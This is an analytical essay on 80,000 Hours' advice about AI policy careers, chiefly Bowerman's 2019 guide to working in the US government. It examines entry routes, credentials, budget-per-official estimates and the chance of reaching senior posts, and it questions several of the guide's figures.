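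Some people did not need to change fields. An economist who studied unemployment could keep doing so and contribute her knowledge as AI began to affect more jobs. Dafoe himself had spent years studying the causes of war between great powers, and had planned to turn to AI once he had tenure. He used to tell friends there was still time because machines played Go worse than people did. When DeepMind revealed AlphaGo in 2016, he decided not to wait and contacted Bostrom.

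When Wiblin asked what he would look for in a doctoral student, Dafoe named intelligence and drive, and said he knew of nothing that distinguished this field from others. He said even people from less useful backgrounds could probably retrain within a year and produce something of value. His view is much more encouraging than Flynn's account of a rare aptitude, though Dafoe offered no more evidence for it and was also trying to attract people. The two views are compatible if only a few researchers need to do disentanglement and the rest can study questions that others have defined.

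### What the agenda left unsolved

The agenda showed how the questions were connected, but it only partly removed Flynn's bottleneck. Some of the questions can be studied separately, as Flynn had hoped. For example, a historian can work out why the Baruch Plan failed without a theory of superintelligence. Others still depend on each other. Dafoe put the possibility of sudden, broad progress first in the technical cluster because, if it happened, much of his proposed research on the order in which abilities would arrive would be unproductive. Readers still had to choose a project without knowing whether it would matter.

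Dafoe did not think the problems were intractable. He told Wiblin that people in the field had many ideas nobody had written up, because speaking at events and building a community left too little time for research. If he was right, the field was short of experienced researchers' time as well as conceptual talent. A published agenda saves these researchers some explaining, but it also attracts newcomers who want supervision. Dafoe's account supports those of Flynn's reviewers who had doubted that disentanglement was the central problem.

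The agenda was even less useful to people who wanted to implement policy. Dafoe said in the interview that his group had begun to see some possible recommendations but needed to do a lot more work before advocating them. In a late 2021 copy of its entry on the path, 80,000 Hours still wrote that researchers had not formalised the key questions and that the field needed disentanglement, although that sentence may have survived from an earlier version.

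### Advice from specialists

Flynn's list of useful expertise had begun with China, and 80,000 Hours published a separate article in 2018 on becoming a China specialist. The AI policy entry suggests research at Chinese think tanks such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, where people could write recommendations for the Chinese government or do research that is more public.

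Dafoe's interview contains a good argument for country specialists, though his example was Russia. Media around the world had quoted Vladimir Putin as saying that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. According to Dafoe, this was apparently an off-the-cuff remark to students about their science projects, and Putin had added that Russia would share its AI. But a country may start racing because it believes its rival already is. Someone who knows the language and politics can find out what an official actually said before another government reacts. The same skill would help with China, whose relations with the West Dafoe considered more cooperative than those between rivals in earlier arms races.

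80,000 Hours also tried having a specialist advise people individually. It had already offered personalised coaching on AI strategy on its page for the 2017 Brundage interview, and it later told forum readers that it had hired Bowerman as its in-house specialist on AI policy careers. He had probably joined by the end of 2017, because the review notes describe him as continuing this work in 2018 and do not list him among that year's new staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, he has a doctorate in physics, co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and once advised the office of the president of the Maldives on climate science. He now runs 80,000 Hours.

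80,000 Hours ran the trial because it believed that experienced people could make the most valuable career changes, but that a generalist did not know enough about their fields to advise them. If the trial worked, it thought it might hire three to five specialists for its main problem areas. By the end of 2018 it had advised only 46 people on AI policy in this way.

Using its original ratings, 80,000 Hours calculated that specialist advice on AI policy had produced 0.3 points per hour, the same as general advice that year. At that rate, one career change rated 10 took about 33 hours of advice. After it revised the weights, the figures were 0.7 for AI policy and 0.4 for general advice. The 0.7 figure is suspicious, because the new weights alone should not have more than doubled the total. They raised the value of a change rated 100 by only half, and 80,000 Hours recorded no higher-rated change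 that year. The organisation warned that it had checked these notes less carefully than the main review. It also said it was too early to judge the trial, because a top-rated change took 1.2 years on average to show up after the advice. It estimated that specialist advice was between about as good as general advice and "a fair bit more effective", and might prove many times better in the long term.

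Bowerman also surveyed 134 people in the effective altruism community about what stopped them from entering AI policy. The main obstacle was a lack of information about concrete options, followed by a lack of credentials and funding. Bowerman wrote the January 2019 article on US AI policy careers to provide the missing information. 80,000 Hours also considered setting up an AI policy scholarship but gave it a low priority.

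## The 2019 guide: the argument for working in the US government

Bowerman wrote his article because he often met people who did not see why the US government mattered so much to the long-term effects of AI, or how to get a job there. He gave this reason when introducing 80,000 Hours' podcast interview with OpenAI's policy staff in early 2019. The EA Newsletter (2019) described the article as the most in-depth 80,000 Hours had released.

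Flynn had already advised people to seek influential jobs in the federal government while researchers worked out a strategy. Bowerman also saw government jobs as preparation. The original summary, which 80,000 Hours posted on the EA Forum, refers to jobs that "may one day" let people work on the most relevant parts of AI policy. Bowerman added a long argument that this preparation was worthwhile, with estimates of how much officials control and how many people the field could use.

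Most of the argument survives only in the July 2023 revision. The original contents list has headings for the arguments on both sides and for the risk of doing harm, so the 2019 argument probably had much the same structure, but the details could have been added later.

### What the interviews could show

According to the 2019 announcement, 80,000 Hours drew on multiple conversations with three senior government officials, three federal employees working on science and technology, and three congressional staffers. It also spoke to several people who had advised the government from universities and nonprofits, and to AI researchers and experts at foundations. Neither Brundage nor Flynn had included as much testimony from people in government.

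In the revision, 80,000 Hours reported that most of the mid-level and senior federal employees it spoke to could describe a large positive effect they had had. Some said they had started programmes worth tens of millions of dollars, saved hundreds of millions, or moved billions to what might be a better use. 80,000 Hours had not been able to check these stories, so it concluded only that such people feel they sometimes have a large influence.

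Interviews like these are useful for learning how officials influence policy. The officials said they rarely made remarkably good things happen, and more often stopped policies that would have done unintended harm. An outsider might not have guessed this, and it partly answers Flynn's worry that nobody knew which policies to promote, because an official doesn't need a complete strategy for advanced AI to recognise that a draft rule would make AI developers hide their accidents, and object to it.

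The interviews are much weaker evidence of how often people succeed. The list includes people who had got into government or advised it, but 80,000 Hours did not mention talking to anyone who had tried this career and given up. Successful officials may also overrate their own part in a decision that many people shaped, and they cannot know what someone else in their job would have done. The revision gives conflicting advice on the speed of promotion, and a handful of conversations cannot show what is typical. Some people expected ambitious entrants to reach influential posts much faster than usual, while others thought promotion was slower in government than elsewhere because government was less meritocratic.

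The article was also connected to the earlier advice. Its acknowledgments list Flynn, Dafoe and Clark for comments or conversations, and Brundage, Beckstead and Leung among the people who helped shape it.

### Why the US government

The 2019 summary calls the US government a likely "key actor" in how society develops and uses advanced AI. This was a forecast, because private companies were doing most of the leading research at the time. In a passage of the older text that Giving Compass reproduced, 80,000 Hours said it had "not seen evidence of much engagement" by governments with the more speculative, long-term risks.

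The revision gives three reasons for the forecast. Governments usually get involved when a technology changes society quickly. The US armed forces have stayed ahead of their rivals largely through better technology, so they would probably want advanced AI too. Unlike any company, the government can also tax, regulate, bring antitrust cases and require companies to put its contracts first.

Bowerman turned out to be right about this fairly soon. By July 2023, 80,000 Hours could quote President Biden saying that managing the risks of AI would require new laws, regulations and oversight. But the change came awkwardly fast for anyone who had followed the advice. Someone who started a two-year master's degree in autumn 2019 and then joined the government would have worked there for only about two years when Biden spoke.

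The main risk described in the article, already in its 2019 summary, was a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which developers who expect large rewards for being first may cut their safety work to get ahead. Governments could prevent such a race or contribute to one. For example, a law requiring all American developers to run the same safety tests would remove the advantage one could gain over another by skipping them. But the law would not bind foreign developers, and officials who feared falling behind might press American companies to go faster.

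A note in the revision credits Ben Buchanan, a scholar of international security, with pointing out that a country that has decided not to race must also convince its rivals of this. States have often misread each other, and diplomats and intelligence analysts do much of the work of conveying and judging such intentions. This supports the case for having people in government who understand AI, since a company's policy team cannot negotiate a treaty or inspect another country's laboratories.

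The focus on the United States depended on where the top AI companies were. When a forum reader asked about the European Union in the comments on 80,000 Hours' announcement, Bowerman replied that AI policy work there was also likely to be valuable, but that few if any of the very top AI companies were in the EU, apart from DeepMind, which would soon be outside it because of Brexit. He did not discuss whether a large market like the EU could influence foreign companies by setting conditions for selling to its residents.

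80,000 Hours also argued that the government was short of AI expertise. In the revision, it reported that speakers had complained about this at every national security and technology conference it had attended. It conceded that much of the demand was probably for machine learning engineers and other technical specialists, so the complaints are only indirect evidence of demand for policy people. But it thought there was also demand for policy staff with technical knowledge, and that people concerned about AI had neglected government more than they had neglected the leading companies.

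Clark agreed about the shortage. When Wiblin asked on 80,000 Hours' podcast how someone should choose between OpenAI and the US government, Clark said he would mostly encourage them to join the government. He thought the government knew very little about AI and had no real opinions on it, and that hundreds more people there would make his own team much more effective. This advice went against OpenAI's interest in hiring, although the company also stood to gain from officials who were easier to talk to.

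Finally, 80,000 Hours argued in the revision that government was a good career even if AI policy did not work out. Someone in a national security job could switch to preventing biological catastrophes or a war between great powers. Officials also learn to manage people and projects, which helps if they leave. An influential official can work on something else if AI turns out to matter less than expected, but one who never becomes influential will probably have little effect on pandemics or wars either.

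### How much money an official oversees

To show that individual officials could matter, 80,000 Hours divided the discretionary federal budget, the part that Congress sets each year, by the number of people at different levels of government. The text gives this budget as $1.2 trillion, but the figures in the accompanying table do not match it.

| Group | Number of people | Budget per person as printed | Budget per person at $1.2 trillion |
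|---|---|---|---|
| All federal employees except postal workers | 2.3 million | $700,000 | $520,000 |
| Federal employees in Washington | 370,000 | $4.6 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior Executive Service and political appointees | 12,000 | $142 million | $100 million |
| Political appointees | 4,000 | $425 million | $300 million |

The printed figures match a budget of $1.7 trillion. According to a note, the budget had risen to that amount in 2022, after the article first came out. So $1.2 trillion is probably the 2019 figure, and someone seems to have updated the table without changing the sentence above it. The last column is the best guess at what readers saw in 2019, assuming the staff numbers have not changed.

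The mistake has little effect on the argument, because $300 million a year is still a lot of money. The method is a bigger problem, because each row divides the whole budget among a different group. This counts every dollar four times, once for the appointee and again for each group below her. 80,000 Hours acknowledged the double counting and called the heuristic very rough. It guessed that the method greatly overstated the influence of junior people and understated that of senior ones.

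An appointee who oversees $300 million may be free to redirect only a small part of it, because Congress sets the budget and the law restricts its use. If she can redirect 1%, she controls $3 million a year. That is still far more than most people could donate, though she cannot spend it on whatever she thinks best.

An average also doesn't show whether a job involves AI. 80,000 Hours noted that very few of the 4,000 political appointments did. It added that some of the most important actions, such as negotiating an agreement to avoid a race, might cost almost nothing. The table is reasonable evidence that senior officials can matter, but it doesn't help estimate how much they can do about AI.

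### The chance of reaching a senior post

The influence is mostly at the top, so the argument depends on how many people get there. The Senior Executive Service (SES) is the highest layer of the permanent civil service, just below the political appointees. 80,000 Hours estimated that the average employee would spend 6% of their career in the SES, using what it called a very simplistic model in which only Washington employees join it. It then guessed that its average reader had a better than 6% chance of reaching the SES after taking a federal job in Washington.

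The 6% does not follow from the numbers in the revision, which gives about 7,000 SES posts and 370,000 federal employees in Washington. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.9%, and adding the 4,000 political appointees raises the share to about 3%. For the SES posts alone to make up 6%, the workforce would have to be about 117,000. Perhaps the original used a narrower definition of Washington or left out employees who were unlikely to compete for senior posts, but 80,000 Hours did not publish the inputs.

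The guess about readers might still be right, because people's chance of getting into the SES differs from the average share of a career spent there. On the 1.9% figure, employees would spend an average of about nine months of a 40-year career in the SES, with most spending no time there and a few spending years. If those who got in stayed for ten years each, about 7.6% of employees would have to get in. On the published figure of 6%, the average would be 2.4 years, and 24% of the federal workforce in Washington would have to get in, which is hard to believe.

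Even the 7.6% estimate holds only if everyone stays for 40 years. If the average federal career lasts 20 years, the chance falls to 3.8%. 80,000 Hours expected its readers to do better than average, partly because many of them had or could get degrees from prestigious universities. That judgement is plausible, but the model provides no evidence for it.

The difference between 1.9% and 6% matters for 80,000 Hours' comparison of government work with "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary. 80,000 Hours reasoned that everyone competes for money, while fewer people compete to influence government budgets, so an equally able person should gain influence over more money in government. If an SES member oversees $100 million and can redirect 1% of it, or $1 million a year, then an employee who spends 6% of a career in the SES redirects $60,000 a year on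 average. At 1.9% the average is $19,000, which many well-paid professionals could give away. The 1% is invented, so this example cannot settle the question, but it shows that a large budget per senior official does not by itself make government the better choice for a typical entrant.

The claim about weak competition also needs qualifying. Some people want power as much as others want money, and elsewhere in the revision 80,000 Hours called the shortcut through universities and think tanks to a political appointment "extremely competitive".

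### How many people the field could use

According to the 2019 summary, there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise. The calculation behind this claim appears only in the revision. 80,000 Hours thought it would be valuable to have at least 20 senior people with a background in advanced AI, because at least that many senior offices were likely to be involved. If a typical entrant had a 10% chance of reaching a senior role, it would take an average of 200 entrants to produce 20 senior people.

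The same calculation gives 400 entrants at a 5% chance and 100 at a 20% chance. So "hundreds" is about right over a fairly wide range of chances, if 20 is the right target. 80,000 Hours did not explain how it counted the senior offices or where the 10% came from. That 10% is also higher than the 3.8% and 7.6% estimated above for an average employee.

The calculation also counts everyone who reaches a senior role towards the 20, but some will end up in offices that have nothing to do with AI. If half do, the field needs 400 entrants. If people enter steadily and those who succeed hold a senior post for 10 years of a 40-year career, 200 entrants will produce 20 senior officials, but only about five will be in office at any one time. Having 20 in office when an important decision comes up would take about 800 entrants, or 1,600 if half of those who succeed end up in irrelevant offices.

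These numbers are larger because each entrant is less likely to succeed, which makes the career look worse for each of them. If each had a 1% chance of success, the field would need 2,000 entrants. Room for hundreds of people shows that newcomers would not quickly crowd each other out, but not that any of them would do more good in this field than elsewhere. 80,000 Hours partly acknowledged this, writing that thinking about ideal numbers ignored what people could do instead, and that each additional expert would eventually add less.

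### Why most entrants would achieve little

80,000 Hours already warned in the 2019 summary that the career might have little social impact. In the revision, it called this the median outcome, meaning that at least half of the people working on AI policy would achieve little. It gave an unusually long list of things that all had to go right for someone to achieve more.

An entrant had to be in the right part of the government when the key decisions about AI were made, but nobody could say which part that would be, and agencies might fight over the decisions. 80,000 Hours suggested building a reputation as someone whom officials in other departments would ask for advice. But that takes years, and so does promotion.

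Clark told Wiblin that Bowerman's article had too little on the value of deep expertise in areas like defence. He argued that the armed forces and intelligence agencies had underinvested in technology for years and were determined to catch up, which gave people who cared about safety or coordination a chance to influence them. If Clark was right, someone entering government could improve the odds by choosing defence, though some people would object morally to working there.

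The official must also know what to do. So many people and interests affect a government decision that it is hard to tell whether an action will do good on balance, except when it prevents something obviously bad. 80,000 Hours added that it did not know how much concern for the long-term effects of AI would help someone make better decisions than a typical talented official. This doubt is serious because someone who reaches the National Security Council at the right moment and gives sound advice on AI still makes no difference if the person who would otherwise have had the job would have given the same advice.

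The argument holds only if AI has large possible benefits or dangers, and if coordination between countries and companies is possible but not so easy that it would happen anyway. 80,000 Hours compared ozone depletion with climate change to show how the difficulty of coordination varies. The Montreal Protocol, which took effect in 1989, greatly reduced emissions of ozone-destroying gases. Three decades of talks on climate change had achieved much less, and global carbon emissions were still rising. The ozone problem was easier because industry could replace those gases fairly cheaply, whereas almost everyone emits carbon dioxide.

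AI has something in common with both. If only a few companies and governments can afford to build the most advanced systems, fewer parties need to agree. But each of them may gain a great deal by staying ahead, so holding back could be a much bigger sacrifice than replacing a refrigerant. The comparison suggests that an official could usefully study what makes an agreement less of a sacrifice to join and easier to verify, though it leaves open whether an agreement is likely.

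80,000 Hours had another reason for hesitating about government, at least at the start of a career. In the revision, it recommended a policy job at a leading AI company over a similarly senior one in Washington, because companies were closer to AI development and had fewer senior staff to share the influence, and because people could probably move from them into government later. Clark, who worked at such a company, had given the opposite advice in 2019. The two views are partly compatible, since Clark was considering what the field lacked, while 80,000 Hours was considering what one person could gain.

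### Critical junctures

The last condition involves a "critical juncture", political scientists' term for a moment when a decision fixes a course that is hard to change afterwards. They call this later difficulty path dependence. For example, if the United States refused visas to foreign AI researchers for several years, those researchers might build companies and families elsewhere, and many would not come back when the rules changed.

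The revision listed several ways AI could create such moments, which 80,000 Hours credited to Garfinkel. Tension over AI might contribute to a war that did irreversible damage. There might be a single, brief opportunity to establish a better-coordinated international order. AI might allow the political institutions of the time, including a totalitarian state, to make themselves permanent. Or the winner of a race to develop AI might gain a disproportionate say in later decisions, such as how to use other powerful technologies.

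80,000 Hours stressed that none of this was certain. AI might develop so gradually that no single decision mattered very much, or early advantages might fade. The guide's example was the industrial revolution, which gave some Western countries an economic and military lead that lasted a couple of centuries but was shrinking and might disappear. Even if that revolution was a critical juncture, a clever and well-meaning person living through it would probably have struggled to know how to improve its long-term effects.

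The guide described critical junctures as most plausible if AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work arrived suddenly or unexpectedly. It therefore suggested that readers focus more on sudden scenarios, where they might do the most good, but warned that not everyone in a small field should do the same. This advice fits badly with a government career, because sudden progress would leave the least time for promotion. Recent entrants would be least likely to hold senior posts in the cases where an official could matter most.

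Brundage said in *#54*, the 80,000 Hours interview that followed Bowerman's article, that he now saw signs of more gradual progress. Gradual progress would make a slow career safer but, by 80,000 Hours' reasoning, would also make critical junctures less likely.

Gradual progress does not rule them out, however. On the same podcast, Brundage worried that people might lock in the wrong institutions and norms, including "an AI arms race mentality", long before AI became extremely powerful. Officials can build up a race over many years through budgets, export rules and speeches, so there may be several chances to object, some early enough for a mid-level official to be involved. This is a better basis for recommending government work than a single sudden crisis. The revision also recommends a fitting strategy of choosing the policy areas most likely to create path dependence, such as controls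 on foreign investment, visas for AI researchers, government research spending, and the use of AI in critical military systems.

### Whether the long shot is worth taking

Despite all this, 80,000 Hours recommended the career because of its expected value. When Wiblin asked him about the article, Brundage agreed that working in government could have very high expected utility, but said it could also be "a disaster and a huge waste of time".

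The reasoning is valid if the successes are large enough. Suppose that five conditions must hold: AI has high stakes, the coordination problem is of the right difficulty, a critical juncture occurs, the entrant is in a position to influence it, and she knows what to do. If each has a 50% chance given that the earlier ones hold, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Success must then do at least 32 times as much good as a job whose benefit is certain. If each has a 30% chance, the chance of all five is 0.24%, and success must do more than 400 times as much good. People who differ moderately about each condition can therefore reach very different estimates of the career's value.

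80,000 Hours did not publish probabilities for these conditions or estimate the benefit. It relied on the idea that a catastrophe from AI would be so bad that even a small chance of helping to prevent one was worth a great deal. This reasoning may justify choosing AI policy over an ordinary job. It is less useful for choosing between AI policy and technical safety research, because both aim to prevent the same catastrophe. People making that choice need to compare their chances of making a difference in each.

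Recruiting many people removes only part of the risk. If 200 people enter government, it matters little if one of them isn't promoted, because others will be. But the first three conditions hold or fail for everyone together. If each has a 50% chance, all three hold only one time in eight, and otherwise nearly all 200 will have little effect on AI. 80,000 Hours recognised this when it called the career a low-probability bet on the whole area as well as on the individual.

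The possibility of doing harm also reduces the career's expected value. In the revision, 80,000 Hours warned that some kinds of government involvement could make a race worse. Suppose an official has a 3% chance of doing 1,000 units of good and a 2% chance of doing equal harm by encouraging a race. The career's expected value is then 10 units rather than 30, so a reliable job that does 20 units of good is the better choice. An official who is good at recognising her own mistakes may therefore be worth much more than one who is merely influential.

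However, an entrant doesn't have to commit to 40 years at the start. She can spend five years in Washington, see whether she is good at the work, and leave with useful experience if she isn't, which makes the choice much less risky. This approach works best for testing the conditions that depend on her own career, since she can watch her colleagues win promotion or see which agency gets responsibility for AI. She could wait much longer to learn whether there will be a critical juncture, and it might be over by the time she was sure.

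## The 2019 guide: entry routes, credentials and personal fit

The second half of Bowerman's article gives practical advice on which posts to aim for, how to get a first job and what sort of person does well. Some of this advice certainly dates from 2019, because Bowerman and Michelle Hutchinson, then head of advising at 80,000 Hours, repeated it on the organisation's podcast within weeks of publication. The ranking of the routes and most of the details come from the July 2023 revision.

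### Where to aim

80,000 Hours expected senior people in the federal government and Congress, above all political appointees, to have the most influence over AI policy. The president, the vice president or the head of an agency chooses appointees, often from companies, universities and think tanks, so an outsider can be appointed without years in the civil service. Members of the Senior Executive Service have usually worked their way up inside government. 80,000 Hours thought they could also be influential, and that the position could help them become political appointees.

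An appointee who has served one party may find it hard to work for the other. 80,000 Hours therefore advised readers to think carefully before declaring their political allegiance, and pointed out that civil servants can stay apolitical until someone offers them a top post. Being tied to one party is a drawback for someone who wants to be in government when a critical decision about AI comes up. If the two parties hold the White House equally often and nobody can predict the year of the decision, a partisan appointee has at best an even chance of being in office for it. A career official will be there under either party, but with less say.

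In Congress, people can work for an individual lawmaker or for a committee. Committee staff generally have more influence on legislation, but their jobs are more competitive, so 80,000 Hours suggested starting in a lawmaker's office and moving to a committee later. The revision lists seven House committees and nine Senate committees that might matter for AI, from armed services to banking. The list is too long to help much in choosing a committee, though a job seeker could use it to check whether a lawmaker sits on any of them. The list of agencies is equally broad and has clearly been updated, since it includes the office that runs the government's semiconductor programme, which Congress created in 2022.

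Tom Kalil's career shows how quickly an outsider can reach the centre of government. Kalil, one of the people Bowerman thanked for helping to shape the article, worked on science and technology policy in the White House for 16 years under Presidents Clinton and Obama. In *Tom Kalil on how to have a big impact in government* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), an interview from April, he traced his career back to the summer of 1987, when he volunteered for Michael Dukakis's presidential campaign. There were many candidates at that stage and less competition to help them, and Kalil knew about international trade, on which the candidates disagreed. Dukakis lost the election, but in 1992 some of the same colleagues asked Kalil to write position papers for Bill Clinton. They then recommended him to the head of Clinton's new National Economic Council, and he was working in the White House before he was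 30.

Kalil thought people in their mid-twenties could still do this. He warned that it had "a lot of variance" and suited only people who could accept that their candidate might lose and no job would follow. He also said he had been lucky several times. His story is good evidence that the route exists, but not of how often it works, because volunteers whose candidates dropped out are rarely interviewed. The revised article does not include campaigns among its seven routes, though Brundage had recommended them in 2017 as a place to learn.

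### Seven ways in

80,000 Hours ranked seven ways to start a career, but said the order was highly uncertain and would depend heavily on the reader's background.

| Rank | Route | What it was meant to provide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Policy work or machine learning research at a leading AI company | Skills to take into government later |
| 2 | A fellowship that comes with a government job | First-hand experience, funding, training, mentors and contacts |
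| 3 | Postgraduate study of policy questions about advanced AI | A grounding in the main concepts and practice in original research |
| 4 | A job at a Washington think tank, such as the Brookings Institution | Direct work on AI policy, and a possible shortcut to a political appointment |
| 5 | Internships and staff jobs in Congress | Better connections and more learning than a graduate-entry federal job, and a way onto committee staff |
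| 6 | A prestigious master's or law degree, then a federal job | A more senior starting point |
| 7 | Contracting for a defence or intelligence research agency | A step towards managing research projects, often worth over $10 million a year |

Bowerman named three fellowships on the podcast. Two of them, the Presidential Management Fellowship and the AAAS fellowship for scientists, were already in Brundage's guide. The third, TechCongress, brought people into Congress after perhaps three to five years at large technology companies. Bowerman was more enthusiastic about the AAAS fellowship than Brundage had been, and said its fellows dealt with important issues from their first day. The revision adds the Horizon Fellowship, which did not exist in 2019.

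Fellowships and degrees both let people skip entry-level jobs in the executive branch. 80,000 Hours generally advised against these jobs because it was very difficult to rise from them. It also advised against joining the armed forces to get into AI policy, since a recruit would spend years on unrelated work and compete with many others for promotion. People who had already served might find their experience valuable, particularly in national security.

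Congress could offer people with science backgrounds a different way into AI policy. A lawmaker's small staff has to cover every subject, and 80,000 Hours had heard of such people becoming responsible for important issues they had never studied, because colleagues assumed they knew the most about anything technical. A biologist interested in AI, for example, might write a senator's questions for a hearing on facial recognition, with a week to learn the subject.

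Kalil's interview explains why the contracting route might matter. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had a budget of $3.5 billion and ended each project after about four years, so by his reckoning a quarter of the budget, about $875 million, became available for new projects every year. DARPA's programme managers propose many of these projects themselves. The way to get the agency to fund AI safety research, for example, was therefore to find an excellent scientist with a good idea who was willing to spend four years in Washington. The National Science Foundation, by contrast, usually needs extra money to fund something new, because it will not stop funding physics to make room. Contractors support DARPA's programme managers and often become programme managers themselves. Few readers could do this, because the agency wants people with outstanding technical ability, which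 may be why the route came last.

Unlike Brundage's scheme, this one has no separate track for researchers. 80,000 Hours listed postgraduate research and think tank work as ways into government, and described policy careers as moving between companies, think tanks, advocacy groups, universities and government. Someone might write a thesis on restricting exports of AI chips, spend two years at a think tank turning it into proposals, and then join the Department of Commerce, which controls such exports. 80,000 Hours would have considered this a single career, although it involves a change of track under Brundage's scheme. 80,000 Hours also wanted an academic field of dozens or perhaps hundreds of people studying AI policy, so presumably some would stay in research, but the article has little advice for them.

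Early jobs did not have to involve AI. Someone could gain the experience needed for a later AI post by working on other subjects at the Department of Defense. 80,000 Hours added, probably in 2023, that as interest in AI had grown, it might be better to find work that directly involved AI or other new technologies.

### Why an AI company came first

The article recommends government work, yet oddly puts a company job at the top of its list. Besides the companies' closeness to AI development and the expected ease of moving into government later, 80,000 Hours gave two further reasons. Employees would learn more about AI at a company than almost anywhere else, and they would be less likely to have to work on unimportant problems to win promotion. A federal official may need to manage procurement or write about fisheries before working on AI.

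The advice is therefore to learn about AI at a company first and then move to Washington, perhaps when the government takes a more active part in developing the technology. The revision lists Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Intel and OpenAI as employers. That list cannot be from January 2019, since Anthropic did not exist and Meta was still called Facebook, but the preference for starting at a company may be older.

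The plan depends on the later move into government being easy, and 80,000 Hours gave no evidence that it would be. Someone who spends five years in San Francisco won't make the friends in Washington that the rest of the article says she will need. Officials may also suspect her of favouring her old employer. And if she waits until the government is clearly taking charge of AI, many other people will be applying too.

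Clark's advice to choose the US government over OpenAI surprised Wiblin, but Bowerman largely agreed with it in the discussion after the interview. He thought many more people concerned with the long-term effects of AI should go into government, where elections leave officials less room to think far ahead. OpenAI already had plenty of them. Hutchinson added that government had far more jobs than the few nonprofits in the field, although the government jobs were harder for 80,000 Hours to track.

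Few readers could expect an offer from a leading AI company, since a single team could take only a handful of people, so most had to begin further down the list. OpenAI's policy team was then hiring research assistants and research scientists, and expected to add a project manager. Clark thought project management was a good way in for people from other fields, who could learn about AI from the researchers around them while organising events or running safety reviews.

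### A new employer in Washington

Clark told Wiblin that the field needed more institutions, preferably large, somewhat academic ones with close links to governments. One such institution, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), had just opened at Georgetown University in Washington. Helen Toner, who had commented on Brundage's guide, helped to found it in early 2019. She later described it to the podcaster Jeremie Harris as "something roughly like a think tank" in *The strategic and security implications of AI*.

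CSET was much larger than the groups Brundage had listed. *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), published in July, reports that CSET had received $55 million from Open Philanthropy, the foundation's largest grant so far. That was about six times what Wiblin had expected the whole world to spend on making AI safe in 2017, though CSET would spend the money over several years. The centre studied how new technologies affect national security, and would concentrate on AI for its first couple of years. Toner thought that too few people were studying the detailed questions of what the US government should do. CSET gave people a place to study AI policy full-time near the officials who might use the results, though this was not quite the long-term policy research that Brundage had wanted.

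80,000 Hours promoted CSET's vacancies, and by July its job board listed 70 posts in AI strategy and governance. Two years earlier, Wiblin had been meeting very able people who had hardly anywhere to apply. Many of the listed jobs were too senior for beginners, however, and Hutchinson warned that people might need internships, many applications and a further degree before they were hired. The shortage of candidates could also end quickly. In the Toner interview, Wiblin said that 80,000 Hours' material on operations work had made those jobs more competitive within a year. He also disclosed that CSET's biggest donor funded 80,000 Hours.

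Toner's account of her own work suggests how a think tank could influence policy. A commission that Congress had set up to watch for risks in relations with China asked her to testify about AI, and she answered its advance questions using draft reports her colleagues had already written. Her main message was that the United States could not keep AI within its borders as it might a new aircraft, because AI had so many uses and researchers published almost everything. She suggested testing any claim about AI by replacing the term with "advanced statistics" and seeing whether the sentence still made sense, which a proposal to stop foreigners learning advanced statistics would not.

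Toner had a more modest idea than Flynn's of what someone in government could do. She thought that people with technical knowledge who could work well with officials had many chances to "slightly tweak how things go", even without a detailed long-term plan. Her example, which she admitted was grandiose, was Robert Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis. According to Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy influenced the decisions because he thought more about civilians than others in the room did. If such small changes are common, an official doesn't have to wait for researchers to settle the right strategy. One famous case cannot show that they are common, and Toner called it the sort of opportunity that comes once in many lifetimes.

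### Degrees and what could replace them

80,000 Hours believed that Washington relied heavily on conventional credentials, perhaps more than other places did. So many people work in policy that they often have to judge someone they have never met quickly, and a well-known university makes this easier. One person said that officials who learn that a colleague went to Yale Law School sometimes joke awkwardly that she will probably be their boss one day. 80,000 Hours described the belief that such graduates get more senior posts as "perceived wisdom in DC" and had not collected data to test it.

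The guide estimated that graduates of Harvard and Yale law schools who ran for Congress had between a 1 in 8 and a 1 in 12 chance of winning a seat at some point, compared with perhaps 1 in 40 for congressional staffers. These figures don't separate the effect of the degree from that of the money, ability and ambition of the people who get one, so an ordinary applicant who borrowed to attend Yale should not expect her chances to rise by the full difference.

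The guide recommended a correspondingly narrow range of degrees. The 2019 summary refers to a top graduate school in law, policy, international relations or machine learning. In the revision, 80,000 Hours wanted a top-six law or policy school, or a top-ten computer science department, and accepted economics and a few other subjects as second choices. In 2017, Brundage had recommended about a dozen fields, including philosophy and sociology, and was unsure whether postgraduate study was worth the time. He mainly considered what would help someone understand AI policy, while Bowerman also considered what would help that person get hired in Washington.

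People still had to know about much more than their degree subject. Someone with a machine learning degree, for example, would need to learn how a bill becomes law. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who had recently joined OpenAI, told Wiblin that the work felt like trying to quickly get doctorates in seven subjects, among them game theory, international relations and the technical side of AI. The revised article also lists many useful kinds of expertise, including diplomacy, cybersecurity and chip design.

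Kalil and Clark, both interviewed by 80,000 Hours, had succeeded without the recommended credentials. Kalil had studied at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, a good public university but not one of the most prestigious. Clark had a degree in creative writing and had taught himself about AI while working as a journalist. He said on the podcast that he would have learned faster with an earlier grounding in mathematics and statistics. Many policy people had invited him to meet them because they read his newsletter, *Import AI*. Clark thought a good title or degree was very helpful, but said that an affiliation with a think tank could also get a person into meetings and was easier to obtain.

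This suggests that writing in public is a cheaper first step than law school. Clark urged newcomers to publish a reasoned disagreement with an existing paper, since someone who could find nothing to dispute had probably not understood the subject. Bowerman thought a newsletter was an excellent way to become known, and knew of no good one on AI policy for readers in Washington. He estimated that writing one would take about a day a week. Hutchinson suggested trying a single blog post first. Such writing would show a person whether she liked the work before she paid for a master's degree, though it would not satisfy an employer who insists on one.

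### Working in a bureaucracy

When Bowerman introduced his article on the podcast, he said it suited readers with technical expertise and social skills who were willing to work with many interested parties in slow-moving bureaucracies. According to the revision, officials must meet strict deadlines, wear a suit every day and sometimes carry out plans they disagree with. They earn much less than they could in business, and ambitious ones may work up to 80 hours a week. Their work usually has little effect on a decision because so many other people are involved.

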